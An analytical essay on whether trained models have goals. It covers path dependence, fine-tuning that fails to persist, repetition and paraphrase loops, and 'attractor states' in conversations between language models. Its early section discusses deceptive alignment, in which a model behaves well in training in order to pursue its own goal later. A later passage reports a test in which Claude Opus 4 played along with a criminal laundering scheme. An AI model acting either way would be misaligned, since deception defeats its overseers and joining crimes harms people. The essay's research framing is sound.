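In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger describes two ways training might work. Under *high path dependence*, the final model depends strongly on the route training took through the space of models, while under *low path dependence* different routes lead to much the same model. He treats both as plausible because so little is known about which solutions training tends to reach.

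How to predict a trained model's goal depends on how path-dependent training is. If path dependence is high, one has to consider the order in which the model learns things. It will probably pick up a rough substitute for the intended goal early on, such as "move right", and later training may correct this or only make the model better at pursuing the substitute. A different random seed could lead to a different goal. If path dependence is low, the order hardly matters, and one can ask which goal the training process favours overall among those that fit the data, for example because it is the simplest. Repeating the run would then give the same goal, even if it was the wrong one.

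Hubinger is concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with a goal other than the intended one behaves well in training because doing so serves its own goal later. He argues that when path dependence is low, such a model may be simpler than one that has the intended goal. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of his talk, calls the claims somewhat speculative. One objection is that a deceptive model must also represent the intended goal to imitate it, so it may not be much simpler.

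The experiments suggest that a training method's path dependence can vary with the test inputs and the length of training. The same six runs produced speech models with almost no path dependence on familiar recordings and a good deal on unfamiliar ones. McCoy and colleagues found the same contrast. The two-weight networks with 2% unusual examples still differed after 100 units of time but hardly at all after 500. Which goal a model has matters most in situations where different goals lead to different choices, and those are often unfamiliar. Agreement between models on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that they share a goal.

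### Does fine-tuning last?

Developers first train language models on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune them to be helpful and avoid harm. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, argues that a little unrelated training tends to undo the fine-tuned behaviour, which would mean that this behaviour is not a robust attractor. The paper describes an *elasticity* that pulls a disturbed model back towards its original training.

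A model's fit to a set of texts can be measured by how far it could compress them, since better predictions allow shorter descriptions. On this measure, further training changes the fit less for a larger data set than for a smaller one. The original training data are vastly larger than the fine-tuning data, so further training removes more of what fine-tuning added than of the model's original behaviour. In the experiments, this effect grew with model size and the amount of original training data.

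*Language Models Resist Alignment* acknowledges that its theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and that its experiments did not follow models through all of pretraining and fine-tuning. A pull towards the old behaviour is also hard to distinguish from ordinary forgetting, because a model that is losing its fine-tuning, the most recent change, will often look more like the original model. One could test for the difference by training the fine-tuned model on material unlike the data from either stage and checking whether its predictions move closer to the original model's or only further from the fine-tuned model's.

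Even if a fine-tuned model really is pulled back toward its original behaviour, that wouldn't show that the original behaviour is its true goal. New training data change the loss, so training on them is more like changing the outside condition h in the hysteresis loop than like letting a system return to rest under fixed conditions. But a switch with hysteresis would hold its new state against small changes, and elasticity implies that fine-tuned behaviour often doesn't. The developers can still want the fine-tuned behaviour, just as someone can want a lake to stay clear when it tends to become turbid.

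### What many seeds can establish

The share of seeds that produce a behaviour is an estimate of its basin stability under that training setup. For five seeds and an outcome that occurs half the time, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.22, so five runs can barely distinguish a common outcome from a rare one. If 100 seeds all agree, other outcomes could still occur in up to about 3% of runs. It takes about 1,500 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 500 runs. Developers of the largest models usually have one finished run of each, from which they can learn what that network does but not how typical it is.

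The spread of results across seeds also shows how much of the difference between two training methods may be due to chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report, so results that ignore it look more precise than they are. The same caution applies to claims that a change in training gave a model a better goal.

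If training with different random seeds produces agents with different goals, then the training setup does not produce a single goal. It produces agents that follow green things in some share of runs and agents that follow red things in another. Each agent may still have a single goal, so the several-goals reading applies to the setup and not necessarily to any agent. Some agents had no strong preference between red and green lines. "Red or green" may describe their goal better, provided that they pursue both.

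If training runs with different random seeds produce the same behaviour, that behaviour results from the training setup, but it may not be what the designers wanted. CoinRun agents consistently learned to run to the end of the level. The coin was always at the end in their training levels, so a reward for touching it would have come at the same moment as a reward for reaching the end, and training could not favour either goal. More seeds would have given a more precise estimate of how often agents learn each goal, but the reward could have distinguished the intended goal from the other only in levels with the coin somewhere else.

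## Language models: repetition loops and where long conversations settle

A language model can also settle into a pattern while it is running, after training has fixed its weights. It may repeat the same sentence until someone stops it. When two copies of one model talk with no assigned topic, their conversations often end in much the same kind of exchange. Researchers call these patterns attractors, and some people take one of them as a sign of what a model wants.

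### What counts as the state

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. The weights stay fixed during this process, so the text so far determines all the activations and the resulting probabilities, which makes the text the state of the running system.

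Strictly speaking, no text can be an attractor, because the text gets longer at every step. A model that writes "yes" forever is in a new state after every "yes". But models can use only a limited length of text, the *context window*, so one could count only the tokens in that window as the state. The number of states is then finite, and a program that always picks the most likely token must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, so the cycle might not appear in any run of practical length. If the program instead picks at random and every token has a nonzero chance, the system can leave any pattern.

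Calling something an "attractor" therefore requires a coarser description that groups many texts into one state, for example by topic, style or recurring phrase. The choice of description matters, as it did for Flint's billiard table. "Writing in English" would be an attractor for nearly every English conversation, but an uninformative one. A coarse description also allows only rough predictions, since two conversations about climbing can go different ways because of details that the word "climbing" leaves out. Calling a topic an attractor means that conversations from many different starts usually reach it and, once there, usually stay.

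### Why a repeated sentence is hard to leave

In 2019 Ari Holtzman and co-authors described how language models fall into repetition when the program always looks for the most probable continuation. Each copy of a phrase makes another copy more probable. According to *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Xu and co-authors named this effect *self-reinforcement* in 2022.

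Whether a loop ever ends depends on how fast the chance of leaving it falls.

| Chance of leaving at each repeat | Still looping after 10 repeats | After 100 repeats | Never leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | 0.003% | None |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 1% | None |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 29% | 29% | 29% |

In the last row, the share of runs that never leave is the product ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, which stays above 0.288 no matter how many factors are included. Most of the runs that leave do so in the first few repeats. After ten repeats, the chance of leaving is below one in a thousand and halves with each further repeat. In general, some runs stay forever only if the chances of leaving add up to a finite total, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … does. The chances in the second row also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so every run eventually leaves.

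Once identical sentences fill the model's limited context window, another repeat doesn't change its input, so the chance of leaving the loop stops falling. The loop then behaves like the case in the first row, though perhaps with a far smaller percentage.

*Nucleus sampling*, a common setting, can remove any chance of leaving a repetition loop. Holtzman and co-authors proposed it to reduce repetition. It picks only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 90%, which keeps out very unlikely words while leaving some variety. But if a loop has already made each next token at least 90% probable, that token is the only one the model can pick, and the loop can't end.

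A repetition loop would pass Nagel's two tests. The model can reach it from many starting texts, and if someone altered one copy of the repeated sentence, the earlier copies would probably lead the model back to the old wording. But hardly anyone would call that sentence the model's goal, for much the same reason that Bedau denies that the marble in the bowl has a goal.

### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

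A less obvious loop appears when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. Wang and colleagues had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences, then paraphrase each result, for 15 rounds in all. The wording mostly alternated between two groups of similar versions instead of drifting further and further from the original. In one example, a rule in the United States Senate "serves as a safeguard" in one version, "acts as a protection" in the next, and then "serves as a safeguard" again.

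The difference between two texts here is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The *periodicity* score is 1 minus the average difference between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so a text that alternates exactly between two versions scores 1. On English sentences, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32.

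A simplified case shows why the cycle should have two steps. Suppose each pair of wordings has a score for how naturally one paraphrases the other, the same in both directions, and the language model always moves to whichever other wording scores highest with the current one. Let A–B score 5, B–C 7, C–D 9, and all other pairs less than 5. Starting from A, the model goes to B, then C, then D, and then alternates between C and D. The score never falls from one move to the next, because the model can always return to the previous wording for the same score. With a finite number of wordings, the score must eventually stop rising, and if there are no ties, the model alternates between two wordings from then on.

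The measurements are consistent with this. At first, the models could easily predict each new paraphrase from the previous one, but had difficulty predicting in the other direction. After some rounds, both directions became about equally easy. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Other reversible tasks gave similar results, with scores of 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.65 for making informal text formal.

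They also tried to break the cycle. Switching at random among four prompts did not break it, nor did alternating among four models. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but they still alternated until the output turned into nonsense. The effect of changing 5% of the text after every round depended on the kind of change.

| Change after each round | Periodicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
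| Synonyms | 0.73 |
| Random insertions or deletions | 0.66 |
| Swapped words | 0.62 |

The cycle therefore survives moderate disturbances, including changes to the rule itself. That makes it a better candidate for an attractor than most of the patterns in this section, but not a better candidate for a goal. Each round follows the prompt well enough, expressing the same meaning in new words. But a user who wants fifteen different versions gets about two, so the series as a whole fails, as it did with the diffusion model that always drew the same church.

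### "Spiritual bliss" in conversations between two Claudes

In a *self-play conversation*, two copies of the same model exchange messages with no person taking part. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described such conversations in the system card, the report on a model's testing that a developer publishes with the model. The copies received only a short opening such as "You have complete freedom", and 200 of the conversations ran for 30 turns.

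In 90% to 100% of the interactions, the copies soon discussed consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that nobody had trained the model for it on purpose. The 90% figure in the card refers to the discussions of consciousness, though later accounts sometimes apply it to the blissful ending.

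Two further results matter more for the question of goals. Anthropic ran automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached the same state within 50 turns, so the state does not depend entirely on an open-ended start. When the copies could end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had talked about consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual part.

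The endings changed in later models. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models.

| Model | Common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Capitalised affirmations, infinity signs and festive emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
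| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The blissful ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview most often talked about its uncertainty over its own experience, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about the conversation itself. Average emoji use ranged from 0.2 per conversation for Opus 4.5 to 1,306 for Opus 4.1.

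How a conversation ends therefore depends on how the model was trained. Anthropic notes that the differences look like distinct personalities but leaves open whether they are more than habits of style. The card also reports a "lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". Some pairs began by inventing a small task, such as writing a sonnet together, but stopped pursuing it within a few turns, then either tried to end the exchange or drifted into loops.

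### Twenty debates, and a score that needs care

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied what happens when different models talk to each other. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a claim and the other opposing it. Both received the same kind of instructions and a few arguments for their side. A separate program turned each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar content or style had similar lists. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average for each topic so that the subject of the debate wouldn't dominate the comparison.

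When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages started close to those of the other models and moved towards a region of their own. Ko and Geiping found the same pattern when both copies were neutral "discussants", so the opposing roles did not cause it. They also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, which led to similar regions.

Their main score for the separation of these regions is less informative than it looks. It is the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's own final messages from their centre. The scores run from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance from a set of messages to a point is smallest when that point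 is the set's own centre. Suppose two models both end at −1 half the time and at +1 the other half. Their regions are identical, but the average squared distance between their messages is 2 and the average squared distance from each model's centre is 1, so the score is 2. Half of the eight models in the study scored below 2. The plots, in which the models' paths visibly separate, and the two controls are better evidence.

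#### Which model pulls the other

In debates between different models, the two sides' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play. Some of this is expected because the last messages of one debate answer each other, while the self-play endings come from separate debates. The figure varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer together than in self-play, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart.

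To see which model had moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's usual ending to its partner's and measured how far along it the model had gone. A value of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner's usual ending, and 1 means it moved all the way there.

| Model | Separation score | Average pull towards partners |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.54 |
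| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.67 |

Claude Haiku moved least and pulled all five of its partners more than they pulled it, although the margin over Qwen 3.5 was tiny. Gemini Flash has the highest separation score but moved easily, so a distinct ending in self-play does not make a model hard to influence. GPT-4.1 nano faced only one other model, so the evidence that it is especially malleable is weak. The measure also tends to show some pull where there is none. If a self-play debate happens to end on the side of a model's usual region farthest from the partner, almost any second debate will end nearer to the partner.

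The content of the messages is independent evidence that Haiku influences its partners. Another language model rated each message for traits such as flattery, agreement and commenting on the conversation itself. In self-play, Haiku scored 0.33 out of 1 for commenting on the conversation, and the next-highest model, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.12. Haiku's partners made more of these comments with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Anthropic had found the same focus on the conversation itself in half of Haiku's open-ended conversations, which used a different prompt and involved no debate.

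The roles that Ko and Geiping assigned were often less durable than these habits. After every turn, each model answered a questionnaire about its position. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral answers whichever side they were on, and GPT models told to oppose a claim sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok stayed strongly supportive. For several of these models, the instruction "oppose this claim" did not fix the goal for all 20 turns.

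### Endings in other models, and how much the setup contributes

A LessWrong post by aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), covers a wider range of models. Each model talked to a copy of itself in 30-turn conversations started from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and then write one numbered revision after another. When asked to talk about climbing, it began with ordinary advice, moved to arguments over how gyms grade their routes, and ended by repeating one line about grades being local. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less, and after a few empty messages one copy remarked that exchanging silence was also a loop.

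In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant in its honour. Sonnet then pointed out that they were probably repeating a pattern and suggested that they stop. Grok agreed, but the two still went on to exchange the same few symbols.

The post also follows OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish versions saved at different points in training. The versions trained only to imitate example answers fell into exact two-step loops of polite phrases, often within a few turns. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers brought more variety, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story that kept advancing. The version trained to reason before answering produced rich discussions early in a final stage of reinforcement learning, but by step 2,300, four of the five conversations ended in short meditative lines.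 Five conversations are too few for a reliable percentage, but the kind of ending clearly changed during training.

Some of these results may come from the setup. The five opening prompts all invite the models to explore freely, and one reader found them vaguely hippie-ish, which could encourage spiritual endings. The climbing conversation suggests that GPT-5.2's habits don't depend on such a prompt. What the models know about their partner may also affect the results. In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal write-up of a weekend's trials, two Claudes either argued about which was the real one or worked out that they were in a test and greeted the person running it, so their topics reflected the test as much as the model.

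The problem is more serious when the question suggests a mood. In *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026), Bricknell gave DeepSeek V3 a thousand long conversations and then asked it to "deeply feel into" whichever part of it was most alive. The answers fell into five clusters, and a simple statistical model could predict the cluster from the conversation moderately well. About 20% of the conversations were close to pornographic, which accounts for a "sensual" cluster. A commenter suggested repeating the test with a plainer question, such as asking the model to describe its current processing state. If the clusters disappeared, they would reflect the wording of the question rather than the model. Even clusters that persisted wouldn't be attractors unless the model also moved towards them and stayed there as a conversation continued.

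Self-play is also artificial in that neither side can end the conversation. The program prompts for another message even after both sides have clearly said goodbye. In one group of conversations in the LessWrong post, farewells took up 30% to 50% of the turns. Mythos Preview typically ends up discussing why the conversation won't end, which could hardly happen if the model were able to end it. Several of these attractors may arise because the models have to keep replying after they have said goodbye.

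### Bias, persona or preference

The simplest explanation is that a small bias grows. Ko and Geiping credit the writer Scott Alexander with suggesting that each copy of Claude sends back a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. Suppose every message is 10% warmer than the one before. The warmth about doubles after seven turns and reaches 17 times its starting level after 30. If each message were instead 10% cooler, the warmth would fall to 4% of its starting level after 30 turns. A small change in training could move the factor by which warmth changes each turn from above 1 to below 1, which would explain how an ending can disappear between two model generations. If a person with a steady tone writes every second message, the growth restarts from the same level each time and stays small.

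Amplification also explains why copies that can leave after seven turns don't reach bliss. But it may not require a second copy. Anthropic tested what Mythos Preview does when a user sends only the word "hi" every turn. After about seven turns of puzzled replies, the model began to tell stories or write imaginary newsletters. These became more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, and its replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji. The user's messages never changed, but the model's own earlier messages were also in its context, and it can amplify those by itself.

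*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an essay that compares three explanations, also favours the one based on the dynamics of conversation. It proposes that some property increases with every turn, such as simplicity, certainty, self-reference or the difficulty of disagreeing. For example, "everything is one" is simple and hard to contradict. Increasing simplicity fits Claude Opus 4 but not GPT-5.2, whose procedures became more detailed as the conversation went on, so the property would have to differ between models.

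#### The assistant character wearing off

Other explanations concern the *persona*, the character in which a model answers. *Persona drift* is a gradual departure from the character the developer intended. Ko and Geiping cite a study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Another study they cite found a direction in a model's activations, the "Assistant Axis", along which the activations shift during long conversations, especially those about the model itself. One view is that the developer's description of the assistant is too vague to specify how the assistant behaves without a user, so the model falls back on the behavior that training reinforced most.

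The LessWrong post considers a related idea, that long self-play gradually undoes the assistant training and the model reverts to a raw text predictor. The OLMo results only partly support this. Early versions repeated themselves more, as raw text predictors tend to, but they repeated polite offers of help, which are the assistant character's most basic behavior. The meditative endings appeared late in training, when the model was furthest from a raw text predictor.

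In 2023, Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to play a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Nardo called this the "Waluigi effect", after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi, and argued that the villain is an absorbing state. A villain may behave well for a while as a disguise, but a good character has no reason to behave like a villain, so a single piece of bad behaviour rules out the good character.

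Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to its character being sincere and 20% to its being a pretender. The sincere character is always polite, and the pretender is polite 90% of the time. After ten polite messages, the pretender's probability has fallen to 8%. After one rude message, it is 100% and stays there. Nardo described this asymmetry, but it doesn't imply that most conversations turn rude. If the model keeps revising the probabilities in this way, only 20% of conversations ever turn rude, which is the share that started with a pretender. For nearly all of them to turn rude, the pretender's probability must stop shrinking. If it never fell below 1%, each message would have at least a 0.1% chance of being rude, and at least about 63% of conversations would turn rude within 1,000 messages. The two cases differ in the same way as the last and first rows of the table of repetition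 loops.

There is also some evidence that a model can leave a villain's role after taking it on. The system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a test in which the model played along with a criminal scheme and set out hidden networks, cryptocurrency laundering and secret drop points. Later in the same conversation, it wrote Zen phrases about a gateless gate. Anthropic presents this as a typical example of a test that ended in the blissful state.

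#### Does the model prefer the state?

The essay's second explanation is that the model likes bliss and heads for it when there is no user to help. A reader argued that Anthropic had practically proved this, because Claude Opus 4 described transcripts of these conversations as joyous and thought such interactions should continue. The essay's author answered that calling a state joyous is different from steering towards it. Claude would probably describe many other states as joyous, and the author doubts it has much insight into its own workings.

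Anthropic's experiments on the model's choices between tasks support the same conclusion. The tasks Opus 4 favoured most included writing a guide to building a low-cost water filter and writing a short philosophical poem. If preference alone decided where free conversations went, we would expect more of them to be about water filters. Opus 4 also tended to prefer tasks that left the choice of content open, but that preference doesn't favour any particular ending.

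If the copies had wanted to reach the blissful state, they could have kept talking, but they stopped when they had the option to leave. This is more direct evidence against a preference, though they may not have known what was coming and might still like the state once they reach it. Mythos Preview gives clearer evidence, because its most common ending consists largely of attempts to finish the conversation, which would be strange if it had been trying to reach that state.

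### Interrupting a conversation

A better test is to interrupt the conversation and see whether the model works to return to its earlier state. Someone could stop two copies during a blissful exchange, give them an unrelated task such as planning a train journey, and then let them continue. The result would depend on what earlier text was still in their context.

| What the models see after the interruption | What a return would suggest |
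|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation and the task | The earlier text may be continuing its own pattern, as in a repetition loop |
| Only the task | The state has a large basin of attraction |
| Only the task, with the usual route blocked | The models may be seeking the state itself |

For the last row, the experimenter could forbid emoji and spiritual vocabulary, or supply a partner that keeps changing the subject. A model with the state as its goal should find another way to reach it, for example by asking the partner to return to the earlier topic or by finishing the task quickly to leave room for it. When given a choice, the model should also give up something to reach the state, such as a task it usually prefers. A model that only amplifies whatever is in its context would follow the new partner's lead. This test is like adding a crossing between two valleys, except that a language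 model, unlike a ball, can use the crossing.

The closest existing experiment, in the LessWrong post, gave GPT-5.2 a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that forbade it to design frameworks, use version numbers or write structured lists. The conversation between two copies began with ordinary remarks about busy but unsatisfying days. By turn 22 one copy was offering the other a branching decision procedure, and by the end they had agreed on a set of rules for writing a paragraph. The old behaviour returned despite an explicit obstacle, whereas an obstacle would stop the marble in the bowl from returning to the bottom.

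By the standard of Dickinson's test with the rat, this looks more like a habit than persistence towards a goal. Over some 20 turns, GPT-5.2 moved in small steps into something that its instructions had declared a failure, and it continued without any visible attempt to get round the rules. The long list of forbidden things may even have helped them to keep appearing, since those words remained in the context throughout. Adding a request to talk about climbing to the same prompt changed the topic more easily than the style. All three runs stayed on climbing, but their analysis of slipping feet and overloaded hands became as technical as one of GPT-5.2's protocols.
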